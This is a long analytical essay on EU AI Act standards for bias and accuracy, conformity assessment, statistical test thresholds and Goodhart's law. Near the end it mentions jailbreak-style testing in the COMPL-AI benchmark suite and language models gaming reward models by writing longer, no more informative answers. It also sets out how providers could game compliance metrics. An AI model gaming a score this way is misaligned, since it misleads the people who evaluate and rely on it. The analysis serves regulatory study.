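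The choice of groups can hide differences in selection rates. Suppose a tool selects 60% of younger women, 20% of older women, 20% of younger men and 60% of older men, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do younger and older applicants. The differences appear only in a test that combines sex and age. TR 24027 mentions this possibility but lets the provider decide whether to treat characteristics separately or together.

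ISO/IEC followed the report with a technical specification, TS 12791, which does contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) asks an organisation to identify the people its system could affect, including "at-risk groups" that unwanted bias could harm. Its final draft then sets out two kinds of test:

1. **Static testing** examines the training data without running the system. The organisation measures data quality for each at-risk group, for example whether one group's records have more missing values than another's.
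2. **Dynamic testing** runs the model and then the whole system, on data separate from the training data, and compares how correct the results are for different groups.

Testing the whole system matters because bias can enter through data preparation or the way users respond to what they see on screen. The organisation must also test extreme inputs for each at-risk group. This connects bias with robustness, since a speech recogniser might handle background noise well for native speakers but badly for non-native speakers.

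TS 12791 refers to TR 24027 for suitable metrics and requires a written rationale for the choice. The organisation sets its own tolerances before the evaluation, justifies them and expresses them as numbers where they concern outputs. Setting them in advance makes it harder to choose a convenient pass mark after seeing the results, though the organisation can still set a generous one. If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why.

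The emphasis on "functional correctness", meaning whether the system gives the right results, also favours error rates, which measure correctness directly, over demographic parity, which ignores whether any decision was right. An organisation that followed TS 12791 closely could still compare only error rates and miss the mislabelled applicants in the example above. As a partial safeguard, TS 12791 requires organisations to consider, where appropriate for the use, the unintended effects of labels that stand in for something nobody can observe.

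The specification also lists ways to reduce bias. Developers can rebalance the data, or train a model to reduce both its errors and a measured gap between groups. The list also includes raising decision thresholds, but the effect depends on what the model scores. The specification suggests that this tends to give more people a positive outcome, which is true of a fraud detector because fewer people are flagged. Raising the threshold on a recruitment tool that scores suitability would have the opposite effect.

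TS 12791 covers classification and regression, so it would suit a tool that sorts or scores applicants better than one that writes about them. It contains little more than a sentence on generative systems, recommending benchmarks and prompts that differ only in a person's demographic details. For example, a tester could ask the system to assess the same CV under a man's name and a woman's.

European standards bodies have adopted both TR 24027 and TS 12791, but neither is a harmonised standard, so following them gives a provider no presumption of conformity. A provider can still use them as evidence of careful work. Davis and Schmidt (2025) observe in *Standardised bias?* that TS 12791 avoids directly addressing the contested nature of bias.

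### The draft European standard

prEN 18283 is intended to have that legal effect. According to its summary in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it will set requirements for assessing and treating bias in data, systems and models. DIN's project entry lists an English draft dated November 2026. National bodies normally publish a draft when it goes out for enquiry, so the text has probably reached that stage, although the entry gives no dates for comments.

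If the enquiry began in November and the standard then progressed as quickly as EN 18286, it would be cited between mid-October and mid-November 2027. Providers would then have a few weeks to apply it before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

Davenport (2025), the convenor of the responsible working group, outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It had clauses on how bias appears and how to manage, assess and reduce it. A separate clause covered reducing the impact of bias, which is useful when a provider cannot repair the data but can limit the harm. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading "Measures of bias", so the group was still looking for expertise on the part that would turn the duty into a measurement. The 2026 draft may well have filled that gap.

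The most debatable part of DIN's summary is its description of the bias the standard covers, which includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Some such limit is necessary if bias means any systematic difference in treatment. For example, a recruitment tool should treat people with and without the necessary skills differently, and somebody has to specify those skills.

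But the wording lets firms help define the problem. TR 24027 describes a CV-sorting algorithm that favours years of continuous service and so disadvantages carers returning to work. If the provider and the employer both specify continuous service as desirable, the resulting bias is arguably one they want. The test in Article 10 is instead whether a bias is likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, whatever the provider wanted. The word "and" is also a difficulty, because an employer might object to a gap that the provider considers acceptable.

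The summary qualifies the phrase with "in the context of the AI Act", which could mean that a firm may not want a bias that the Act requires it to address. The word "includes" could also leave room for biases that the firms did not reject. On that reading, the phrase does little harm. Neither DIN's summary nor Davenport's outline shows whether that reading is right, and it would be safer to define unwanted bias by its likely effects on people, in the words of Article 10. If the final text keeps a narrower definition, Annex Z should include the difference, and the presumption of conformity would not cover the biases left out. A provider that read only the main clauses could easily miss this.

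### What equality law asks

Article 10 mentions discrimination that EU law prohibits, so a provider also has to know what that law forbids. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, such as rejecting a woman because she is a woman, from indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. Such a rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

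No fairness metric reproduces that test. The perfect selector picks 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so it fails demographic parity, and that gap could be enough for a rejected applicant to bring a case. The employer would then have to justify its criteria for "qualified". It would probably succeed if the job needs a nursing licence, but it might not if "qualified" means ten years without a career break, even though the tool satisfies equalised odds in both cases.

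*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) examines how the EU's Court of Justice and national courts decide discrimination cases, and finds no consistent rule that a developer could program. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage, how large it must be and what evidence can prove it. Courts have often relied on common sense instead of statistics. The paper concludes that judges should keep this flexibility and that a system cannot determine its own compliance.

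The law also restricts some technical remedies for bias. TR 24027 lists separate cut-offs for different groups as a way to equalise false positive rates. But if one sex or ethnic group has a lower cut-off, two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their sex or ethnicity, and EU law allows this kind of positive action only within limits. A developer who adjusts the cut-offs to equalise the rates could therefore introduce direct discrimination while trying to remove indirect discrimination.

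Measurement is still useful, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot know whether the tool rejects her group more often than others. Judges also cannot rely on common sense to detect patterns across thousands of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept this and propose a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for evidence. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

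For the imperfect tool above, group B makes up 57% of the people rejected and 41% of those accepted. Among qualified applicants alone, it makes up a third of both, so the disparity disappears. It also disappears among the unqualified. A court can then concentrate on whether "qualified" was a fair basis for the comparison. The disparity might also have disappeared if the tester had compared people with the same years of continuous service, so the choice of condition still needs a legal justification.

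*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* goes further toward common numbers and sketches a framework for quantified fairness, partly because unclear guidance could allow existing biases to persist. Davis and Schmidt warn that a standard could be too vague to help anybody or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and social values. They add that European drafters have an advantage over ISO because EU fundamental rights guide their work and they don't need worldwide agreement on what bias is.

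It would help if standards separated what providers must report from what they must achieve. A standard could require providers to report, for each group, how many qualified people were selected and rejected, and how many unqualified people were selected and rejected. A regulator, court or customer could then calculate every metric for yes/no decisions in this section. A requirement to meet one particular metric is much harder to defend. New York City's audit law compares selection rates, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* warns that a system may pass such an audit while other forms of discrimination persist.

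### Testing with sensitive data

All these calculations require the tester to know who belongs to which group. Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs does not remove the bias, because other details can reveal it. TR 24027 gives postcode as a proxy for race and income, and occupation as a proxy for gender. TS 12791 therefore recommends keeping this information separately for testing, so that a credit-rating model can do without gender as an input while its testers still have it.

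Data protection law restricts this most tightly for "special categories" such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a provider can usually test for those biases under the ordinary rules. Ethnic bias is harder to test for. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to the AI Act, permits providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Besides the deletion rule and the preference for other data, it sets these conditions:

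- technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)
- strict control and documentation of who has access
- no transfer to other parties, and no access for them
- a record of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The permission already applies so that providers can prepare for the duty to examine data for bias, which starts in December 2027 at the earliest. It extends to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, although Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. They are included partly because bias can arise from how a deployer uses a system. The law's preamble also mentions that tools that assess applications for public permits and licences can keep certain groups from public services.

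According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission proposed a test of "necessity" for using special-category data to detect bias, which the Council and the Parliament raised to "strict necessity". Mondaq reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the proposal's general aim but listed this use of special-category data among their key concerns.

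The conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they also make bias harder to check. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an independent auditor from repeating the provider's test on the original records, so the auditor might have to rely on the provider's counts or watch the provider run the test. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected a bias, so it cannot run the same test on the next version of the tool and may have to ask new applicants for the information.

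Some of them will refuse, and figures for small groups are unreliable anyway. If 5% of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and a quarter of those are qualified, their true positive rate is calculated from 12 or 13 people. Changing one of those decisions shifts the rate by about eight percentage points, more than the five-point limit in the earlier example.

A standard will probably not explain when the use of sensitive data is "strictly necessary". Davenport said in June 2025 that his group was not standardising the permission to use such data, which was then still part of Article 10. The provision is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and the committee had neither earlier work to build on nor the specific knowledge. He asked how anyone would standardise "strictly necessary" and said that help would be welcome there too.

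## Who decides what score is good enough and who checks it

The European drafts usually let the provider decide what score its system must reach. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also checks whether its system has passed.

### From acceptable risk to a pass mark

The AI Act spreads the decision over several steps:

1. The provider decides how much risk is acceptable (Article 9).
2. It fixes metrics and thresholds before it tests the system (also Article 9).
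3. It records the metrics, its reasons for choosing them and the expected accuracy in the technical documentation (Annex IV).
4. It declares the level of accuracy in the instructions for use (Article 15).
5. Either the provider or a notified body judges whether the system complies (Article 43). A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products against EU law.

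The May 2026 draft of the risk management standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, contains an almost identical sentence, so the approach is not new.

Under the draft, the provider's management adopts a policy for setting the criteria. The provider estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm, reduces it, and compares the remaining risk with the criteria. It then judges all the remaining risks together. One annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another covers the evidence behind the criteria. Both are informative, so providers don't have to follow them.

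CEN-CENELEC defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Data can show how many melanomas a detector misses, but not how many misses are acceptable, so "objective" cannot mean that any two providers would choose the same criterion.

Once a provider has chosen a criterion, it still has to convert it into a threshold for a metric. For missed melanomas, the conversion is:

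minimum recall = 1 − (acceptable misses per person examined / share of people with melanoma)

Suppose the provider accepts 10 missed melanomas per 100,000 people examined. In the general population of the earlier example, 200 of those people have melanoma, so recall must be at least 1 − 10/200, or 95%. The detector's recall is 90%, so it fails. In the specialist clinic, where one patient in ten has the disease, the same criterion requires a recall of 99.9%. But the provider could instead have accepted one miss for every 20 people with melanoma, which would require 95% in both places. An inspector could check either criterion against data, but they set very different requirements for the clinic.

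The draft treats the test plan as a written document in the risk management file, which helps an inspector check whether the provider set the threshold before it had the result.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it crucial that providers document how they arrived at the threshold, not just why they chose the metrics. A provider can truthfully declare a recall of 70% in the instructions without showing that 70% is enough. The declaration is still useful because deployers, who must monitor the system's performance, can compare what they see with what the provider declared.

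### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the provider alone assesses its system in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and essential services such as credit. The Act calls this "internal control", and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* gives the provision's original wording. In the eighth area, biometrics, the route depends on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

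| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body; for police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes this role |
| AI in products under Annex I | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often a notified body |

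Providers of biometric systems will need an outside check by a notified body if, in December 2027, the standards on subjects other than quality management are still missing and the Commission has not adopted common specifications.

Under internal control, the provider makes three checks, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the essential requirements. It also verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation. If the maker of the recruitment tool sets a recall threshold of 75% and measures 80%, it can pass its own test, and nobody outside the company has to agree beforehand that missing a quarter of suitable applicants would be acceptable.

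There is a practical case for letting the provider set the threshold, since it has the data and knows the system best. But *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) questions whether a provider can legitimately judge the risk its own product poses to fundamental rights. The paper also raises doubts about notified bodies. Most are private organisations, and their accreditation shows impartiality and technical competence, not expertise in fundamental rights. A notified body also has no official number to apply, so it has to decide whether the provider's threshold is "appropriate" using the same open wording as the provider.

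Outside assessment can fail even when the harm is physical. Gornet and Maxwell cite breast implants and glucose monitors that had serious defects despite bearing the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product complies with EU law. Many consumers mistake the mark for a guarantee of quality or official approval.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are meant to make more assessors available. According to the European Union, notified bodies under product laws such as the one on medical devices may also assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if they meet certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so these bodies will need designation under the AI Act to continue. They can use a single application where the product law provides for one. The Commission itself is responsible for any third-party assessment,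 before sale, of systems that its AI Office supervises.

National authorities monitor systems after they reach the market and can impose fines of up to €15 million, or more for very large companies. Their review may be the first time an outsider examines a recruitment tool's threshold, and by then the tool may already have rejected thousands of applicants.

### Ways to justify a threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in measuring accuracy. The last is the threshold, and it most clearly involves values. It sets how far a system may fall short of an ideal one, and so how much harm is tolerable. A threshold of 90% means little without the other three choices.

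Human performance is the most obvious comparison, but a provider has to decide whether to use an average or an outstanding person, and whether the system must win on every metric. Suppose dermatologists find 92% of melanomas and correctly clear 80% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people of whom 200 have melanoma, the results would be:

| | Dermatologists | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 184 | 180 |
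| False alarms | 19,960 | 4,990 |

The detector misses four more melanomas than the dermatologists but raises 14,970 fewer false alarms. It fails if it has to match their recall. If the provider instead weighs the two kinds of error against each other, the detector does better unless one missed melanoma is worse than about 3,700 false alarms.

This comparison needs a correct answer that does not come from the people being compared. A laboratory can supply one for melanoma. If the labels for a recruitment tool are past recruiters' decisions, those recruiters score 100% by definition. The tool can at best equal them, and the test cannot show whether it chooses better candidates than they did.

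It may be fairer to compare an AI system with the previous procedure than with an ideal expert. In an example from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a hospital's dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other people see a specialist only if their general practitioner notices something suspicious. A detector that replaces the yearly examination should do better than the dermatologists, but one that only supports the general practitioners could do worse than a dermatologist and still help. The same software can therefore be good enough for one intended purpose and not for another. Even if the old procedure scored low, there is a reason to demand more of an AI system, because people may find its decisions harder to contest.

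Some systems perform a task that nobody did before, so there is nothing to compare them with. The provider then has to estimate the harm and decide whether it is acceptable, as in the calculation of missed melanomas above. This is the most direct method, but it requires the provider to state openly how many people it is prepared to see harmed.

The state of the art is another reference point, because the Act's preamble links the appropriate level of accuracy to it. If most comparable detectors reach a recall of 90%, a provider whose detector reaches 75% should explain the gap. But the comparison is valid only if the detectors were tested on similar data, and it cannot show that the usual level is safe. For example, all the recruitment tools on the market might miss a third of suitable applicants.

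These reasons can lead to different conclusions about the same product. A detector with a recall of 90% might outperform general practitioners, fall short of dermatologists and match its competitors. A provider that reports only the most flattering comparison has not given an assessor enough information to judge the threshold.

### What a test without errors proves

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. The detector's measured recall is 90%, plus or minus about four percentage points. If the threshold is 88%, the detector passes on the measured figure but fails on the lower end of the range, 86%. The Act does not specify which figure to use.

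Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose a system makes no errors in 300 independent tests. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the provider can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. For n tests without an error, the upper bound is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

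Medical device manufacturers already use this reasoning to plan tests. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, discuss AI that looks for defects during the manufacture of devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. They give the formula the other way round:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which means the inspection has to catch 299 defective items in a row. Plans that allow misses need more items, such as 473 if one miss is allowed.

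The result for the whole sample does not carry over to small groups within it. If the 300 error-free tests involve 300 different people, the bounds are:

| Group's share of the sample | People tested | Upper bound on the group's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 1% |
| 20% | 60 | 5% |
| 5% | 15 | 18% |
| 1% | 3 | 63% |

The system made no mistakes about the 15 people in the 5% group, yet it could still be wrong about almost one in five of the group's members. To lower the upper bound on the group's error rate to 1%, the provider would need to test 299 members, which would take a random sample of about 6,000 people. Recruiting extra people from the group is much cheaper, as long as they are typical of it.

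Recall is measured only on people who have the condition. A random sample of the general population would need about 150,000 people to contain 299 melanomas. If a group accounts for 5% of melanoma patients, the sample would need about three million people to contain 299 melanomas from that group. Providers will therefore have to collect cases deliberately. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a similar problem in factories, where defects are rare. Good practice there is to use a test set in which 25% to 50% of the items are defective, and to add artificial defects if there are not enough real ones. Artificial cases help only if they resemble the cases the system will be used on.

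The tests must also be independent. In the worst case, 300 photographs of 30 patients may provide little more information than 30 tests, and the upper bound would then be about 10%.

Annex IV requires providers to state accuracy for particular groups, but a percentage alone can mislead. A score of 100% on 15 people looks better than 98% on 3,000, but the upper bound on the error rate is 18% in the first case and about 2.5% in the second. Without setting the threshold itself, a general standard could require providers to report the number of people and the upper bound, and to apply the threshold to that bound.

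### Whether a standard should contain the number

Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards on fundamental rights should define measures but not thresholds. They accept that a product standard may fix a level of fire resistance, but they think such numbers are nearly impossible to set for AI systems at present, because the results depend so much on the data and the situation. They also object in principle to fairness thresholds, which would set an acceptable level of discrimination and let a company declare its system "fair enough" and stop improving it. They would have regulators and judges, rather than a standard, decide which definition of fairness applies to a use and how much accuracy to give up for it.

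The European drafts follow only part of this advice. They leave out numerical thresholds, but the provider then decides first what score is good enough, and a judge reviews that decision only if somebody brings a case. This gives a good deal of power to the company with the greatest interest in a low threshold.

The objection to thresholds is also weaker for some kinds of accuracy than for bias. A minimum recall for melanoma detectors would resemble a fire rating, because their results can be checked against laboratory results. It could keep the worst products off the market, though meeting it would not necessarily mean a product was good enough.

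*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) considers three ways for standards bodies to handle ethical questions. They could answer the questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could follow whatever consensus they find, but this would create a false sense of safety and pass the unresolved questions on to developers and users. The paper recommends the third option, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide in a particular place have the information they need.

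If the provider reported recall and false alarms at several cut-offs, a hospital could choose one that suited its patients and its number of dermatologists. An employer, however, has little reason to demand higher recall on behalf of the applicants whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejects. For recruitment tools, the public part of the reporting matters most, because applicants, trade unions and equality bodies could then see the figures and object. Figures given only in the instructions for use would not give these groups that chance, because the provider writes the instructions for the deployer.

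The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, expected in March 2023 that neither the Act nor its standards would answer the legal and political questions. It found that the time required, the complex process and the dominance of industry kept civil society out of the drafting. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, warns that the Act relies too heavily on private bodies for standards and assessments. These criticisms are a reason not to let a committee of experts set a limit on discrimination, and at least as strong a reason not to let a single company set its own.

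Companies and standards bodies have an interest in legal certainty. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warns that unclear rules and compliance costs could hurt small and medium-sized companies most, as they did under the EU's data protection law. It also acknowledges that precise standards are hard to write for discrimination and other non-physical harms. When EU lawmakers amended the Act, they sought further standards for AI in regulated products, to reduce legal uncertainty and repeated testing.

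If a standard prescribes only a procedure, a small company will know what to test and document, but not whether an authority will accept its threshold. A fixed threshold would help the company more and make it easier for authorities to treat competitors alike. Fixed thresholds best suit narrow tasks with a reliable correct answer and a harm that most people would recognise. The Commission can set them instead of a private committee, by adopting common specifications when harmonised standards do not address fundamental rights well enough. For contested measures, such as the permitted gap between two groups, public disclosure is easier to defend than a fixed threshold, provided that someone outside the company can act on it.

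### COMPL-AI and the scoring of language models

In October 2024, before the official standards were available, *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) presented what it called the first technical interpretation of the Act, with a focus on large language models. The Swiss company LatticeFlow AI developed the framework with ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute.

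COMPL-AI translates the Act's broad requirements into measurable technical ones and assigns benchmarks to each. To test robustness, for example, it slightly rewords questions from existing tests of knowledge and reading and checks how the model's answers change. To test resistance to attack, it tries to make the model break its instructions. The researchers ran the suite on 12 well-known models and found shortcomings, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found gaps in the benchmarks.

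The project shows that much of the Act's language can be turned into tests. But the scores are relative, and the researchers propose no thresholds for compliance, according to *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article about the project. The suite also combines results into an aggregate score, which can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three categories has the same average as one that scores 0.7 in all of them.

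A language model has no single intended purpose, but the Act requires high-risk systems to be judged by theirs. A good COMPL-AI score for a model would not show that a recruitment tool built on it recognises suitable applicants, so the tool's provider would still have to test it.

Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI* reports that a European Commission spokesperson welcomed the study and the platform. Others then used its results as evidence about compliance. INSAIT assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 27 benchmarks and found that they produced less toxic content than the Meta and Alibaba models they were based on. It called this an important aspect of compliance with the Act. Without a threshold, though, the result shows only that DeepSeek's models did better than those earlier models.

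Guldimann and colleagues have kept the suite open for contributions, and their list of tests now includes some that did not exist in October 2024, such as a revised test of factual accuracy. This keeps the suite current, but scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

COMPL-AI has not become an official test. The European Parliament noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, which include large language models. The Commission instead refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

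## Why a metric fixed by law can become a target

If a provider gains a legal advantage by reaching a score, it has a reason to raise the score, and the easiest way to do that may not improve the system. Economists and social scientists described this problem decades before anyone drafted AI standards.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Charles Goodhart (1997) recalls that when he was an economist at the Bank of England, he found a stable relationship between incomes, interest rates and the amount of money people held. The Bank used his work to argue that it could control the growth of money through interest rates, without direct limits on bank lending. After those limits ended in 1971, banks competed for deposits by paying more interest, so much that some customers could arguably profit from borrowing money and depositing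 it. The quantity of money grew much faster than the relationship predicted.

Goodhart turned this into a law in a footnote, which he calls "jocular", for a 1975 conference. The law is that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a regularity that collapses can have been real but dependent on the institutions of the time, which in the Bank's case included the limits on lending.

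Critics blamed the breakdown on lax monetary policy, but the relationship stayed stable for a narrower definition of money that was not the Bank's main measure. Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. A few countries in three turbulent years are not much evidence, but comparing a measure used for control with a similar one that is not is a useful test.

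The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". These are separate harms. A provider that reports a misleadingly high recall for its recruitment tool corrupts the number, while one that rebuilds the tool to do well on the test CVs at the expense of other CVs also makes the tool worse.

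*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own wording is weaker and describes a tendency. A measure can lose some of its value and still be useful, and how much it loses depends on how it fails.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The simplest, selection on noise, can occur without bad intentions. A score is the system's true quality plus random error, so whoever picks the system with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good.

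Suppose a provider trains 100 versions of its recruitment tool. Their true recall averages 80%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The provider tests each version on a fresh sample of 400 suitable applicants, which adds random error with a standard deviation of about two points as well. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then on average:

real lead = measured lead × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

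The two variances are equal here, so half of the best scorer's lead over the average is real. The best of 100 versions will typically score about 87%, seven points above the average, but its true recall will be about 83.5%. If the pass mark is 85%, the provider would probably sell a tool that falls short and honestly believe that it passes. A larger test would help, because with 1,600 suitable applicants in each sample, four fifths of the lead would be real.

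The provider could also test the chosen version once more on new applicants, and the expected result would then be the true 83.5%. The Act's distinction between validation and testing data serves this purpose, but only if the provider doesn't choose another version after seeing the final result.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that selecting on an inexact measure always means selecting partly on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, suggests that this is the easiest of the four problems to solve, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. These views are compatible because an assessor who can't remove the luck from a score can still discount the score, given estimates of how noisy the test was and how much the versions differed.

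Selection still helped in this example, since the chosen tool really is better than the average one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that whether selection helps depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, the harm is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, the highest scores can come with lower quality. The error in a percentage is limited, but rare, large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose two of the 100 versions were trained on the test CVs, so they score 95% although their true recall is 75%. The provider that picks the top scorer then gets one of its worst tools.

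A proxy can also fail at extreme values, where nobody has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Among melanoma detectors with ordinary settings, higher precision may well go with better diagnosis. But a provider can push precision to 100% by raising the cut-off until the detector flags only the ten most obvious cases. If 200 people have melanoma, it misses 190 of them. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because the change in behaviour is sudden.

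The third mechanism is a wrong causal model. Two things can be correlated because they share a cause, in which case changing one does not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a score that favours length will produce longer answers that are no more informative. In bias testing, a dataset with plenty of older women may be associated with low error rates for them, because a careful developer both recruits widely and labels well. If another developer copies its few existing records of older women until the proportions look right, the dataset scores better on representativeness, but the copies add no new information about them.

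Finally, somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's may exploit the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In their model, the person finds something that affects the metric but was constant or unnoticed when the regulator chose the metric. If a robustness standard prescribed two perturbations, blur and one type of random noise, a provider could add a filter that removes only those two. The system's score would rise almost to its level on clean images, but a dirty lens or an unfamiliar camera would cause as many errors as before.

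### When only some qualities earn a reward

Rewarding one quality can damage another even if every score is accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of the results. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance. With one measured and one unmeasured task, and a worker who is indifferent to risk, the best rate is:

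best rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. Suppose B₁ is €100, B₂ is €120 and the fraction is one half. An extra hour on the measured task then displaces €60 of unmeasured work, so the best rate is €40, not €100. If the unmeasured work were worth €200 an hour, the best rate would be zero. Noisy measurement lowers the rate further if the worker dislikes risk.

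The maker of a recruitment tool has a similar choice. Its engineers can raise recall on the test CVs, or they can examine how the tool treats unusual careers that the test set lacks. If the law and customers reward only recall, unusual careers will get less attention. But the two kinds of work can also support each other. For example, correcting wrong labels may improve both. C₁₂ can then be negative, in which case rewarding the measured task more strongly is a good idea.

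Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract may contain no performance pay if an unmeasured quality is essential. Their example is a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not his care. The proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of careful work for a fixed fee. Legislators can't assume that every AI provider will take similar care without an incentive, and they need some basis for keeping bad systems off the market. The proof therefore supports a more modest conclusion for regulation, that less should depend on passing a test when the qualities it leaves out are more important.

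Legal pass marks also differ from the pay in this model, which rises with every unit of performance. A provider that clears a pass mark gains no legal advantage from scoring higher, so the pressure to improve the score is greatest for systems just below the mark. Customers may still give providers a reason to exceed it, since Article 15 makes providers declare their accuracy and a hospital might well prefer a detector with a declared recall of 92% to one with 90%.

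### How a citation adds pressure

Under the AI Act, meeting the clauses of a cited standard earns a presumption of conformity. Gornet and Maxwell argue that this makes a nominally voluntary standard almost compulsory. They read the EU Court of Justice's 2012 *Fra.bo* judgment as showing that other routes to compliance can cost more and take longer. They also quote Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the Court, who thinks no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of ignoring harmonised standards.

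That view probably fits AI in regulated products and biometrics better than the rest of Annex III. A maker of recruitment tools assesses its own system whether or not it follows a standard. Following one would matter mainly if an authority or a customer challenged the result. Customers may still ask for the standard by name because they can't judge a method the maker devised.

A citation also fixes the text of a standard, because it refers to a dated edition, such as the EN 18286:2026 named in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), while developers keep changing their systems. Tamponi and colleagues worry that static standards go out of date. Developers also get more attempts at a test that does not change. If providers tried 10,000 versions of the recruitment tool instead of 100, under the same conditions as before, the best score would rise from about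 87% to 91%. The best-scoring version's true recall would rise only from about 83.5% to 85.5%, so the gap between score and true recall would widen from about 3.5 to 5.5 points.

The Commission proposed measures in October 2026 to speed up standard-setting, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Faster drafting would allow bad clauses to be replaced sooner, but it wouldn't stop providers from tailoring their systems to the metric even when a clause is good.

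### Where gaming could enter

The drafts leave providers several choices that affect a score, though the law or the drafts limit most of them:

| Choice | How a provider could use it | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Report whichever measure looks best | Article 9 requires metrics defined before testing |
| Test data | Leave out difficult cases | Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data |
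| Groups | Merge groups so that differences cancel out | Annex IV requires expected accuracy for specific groups |
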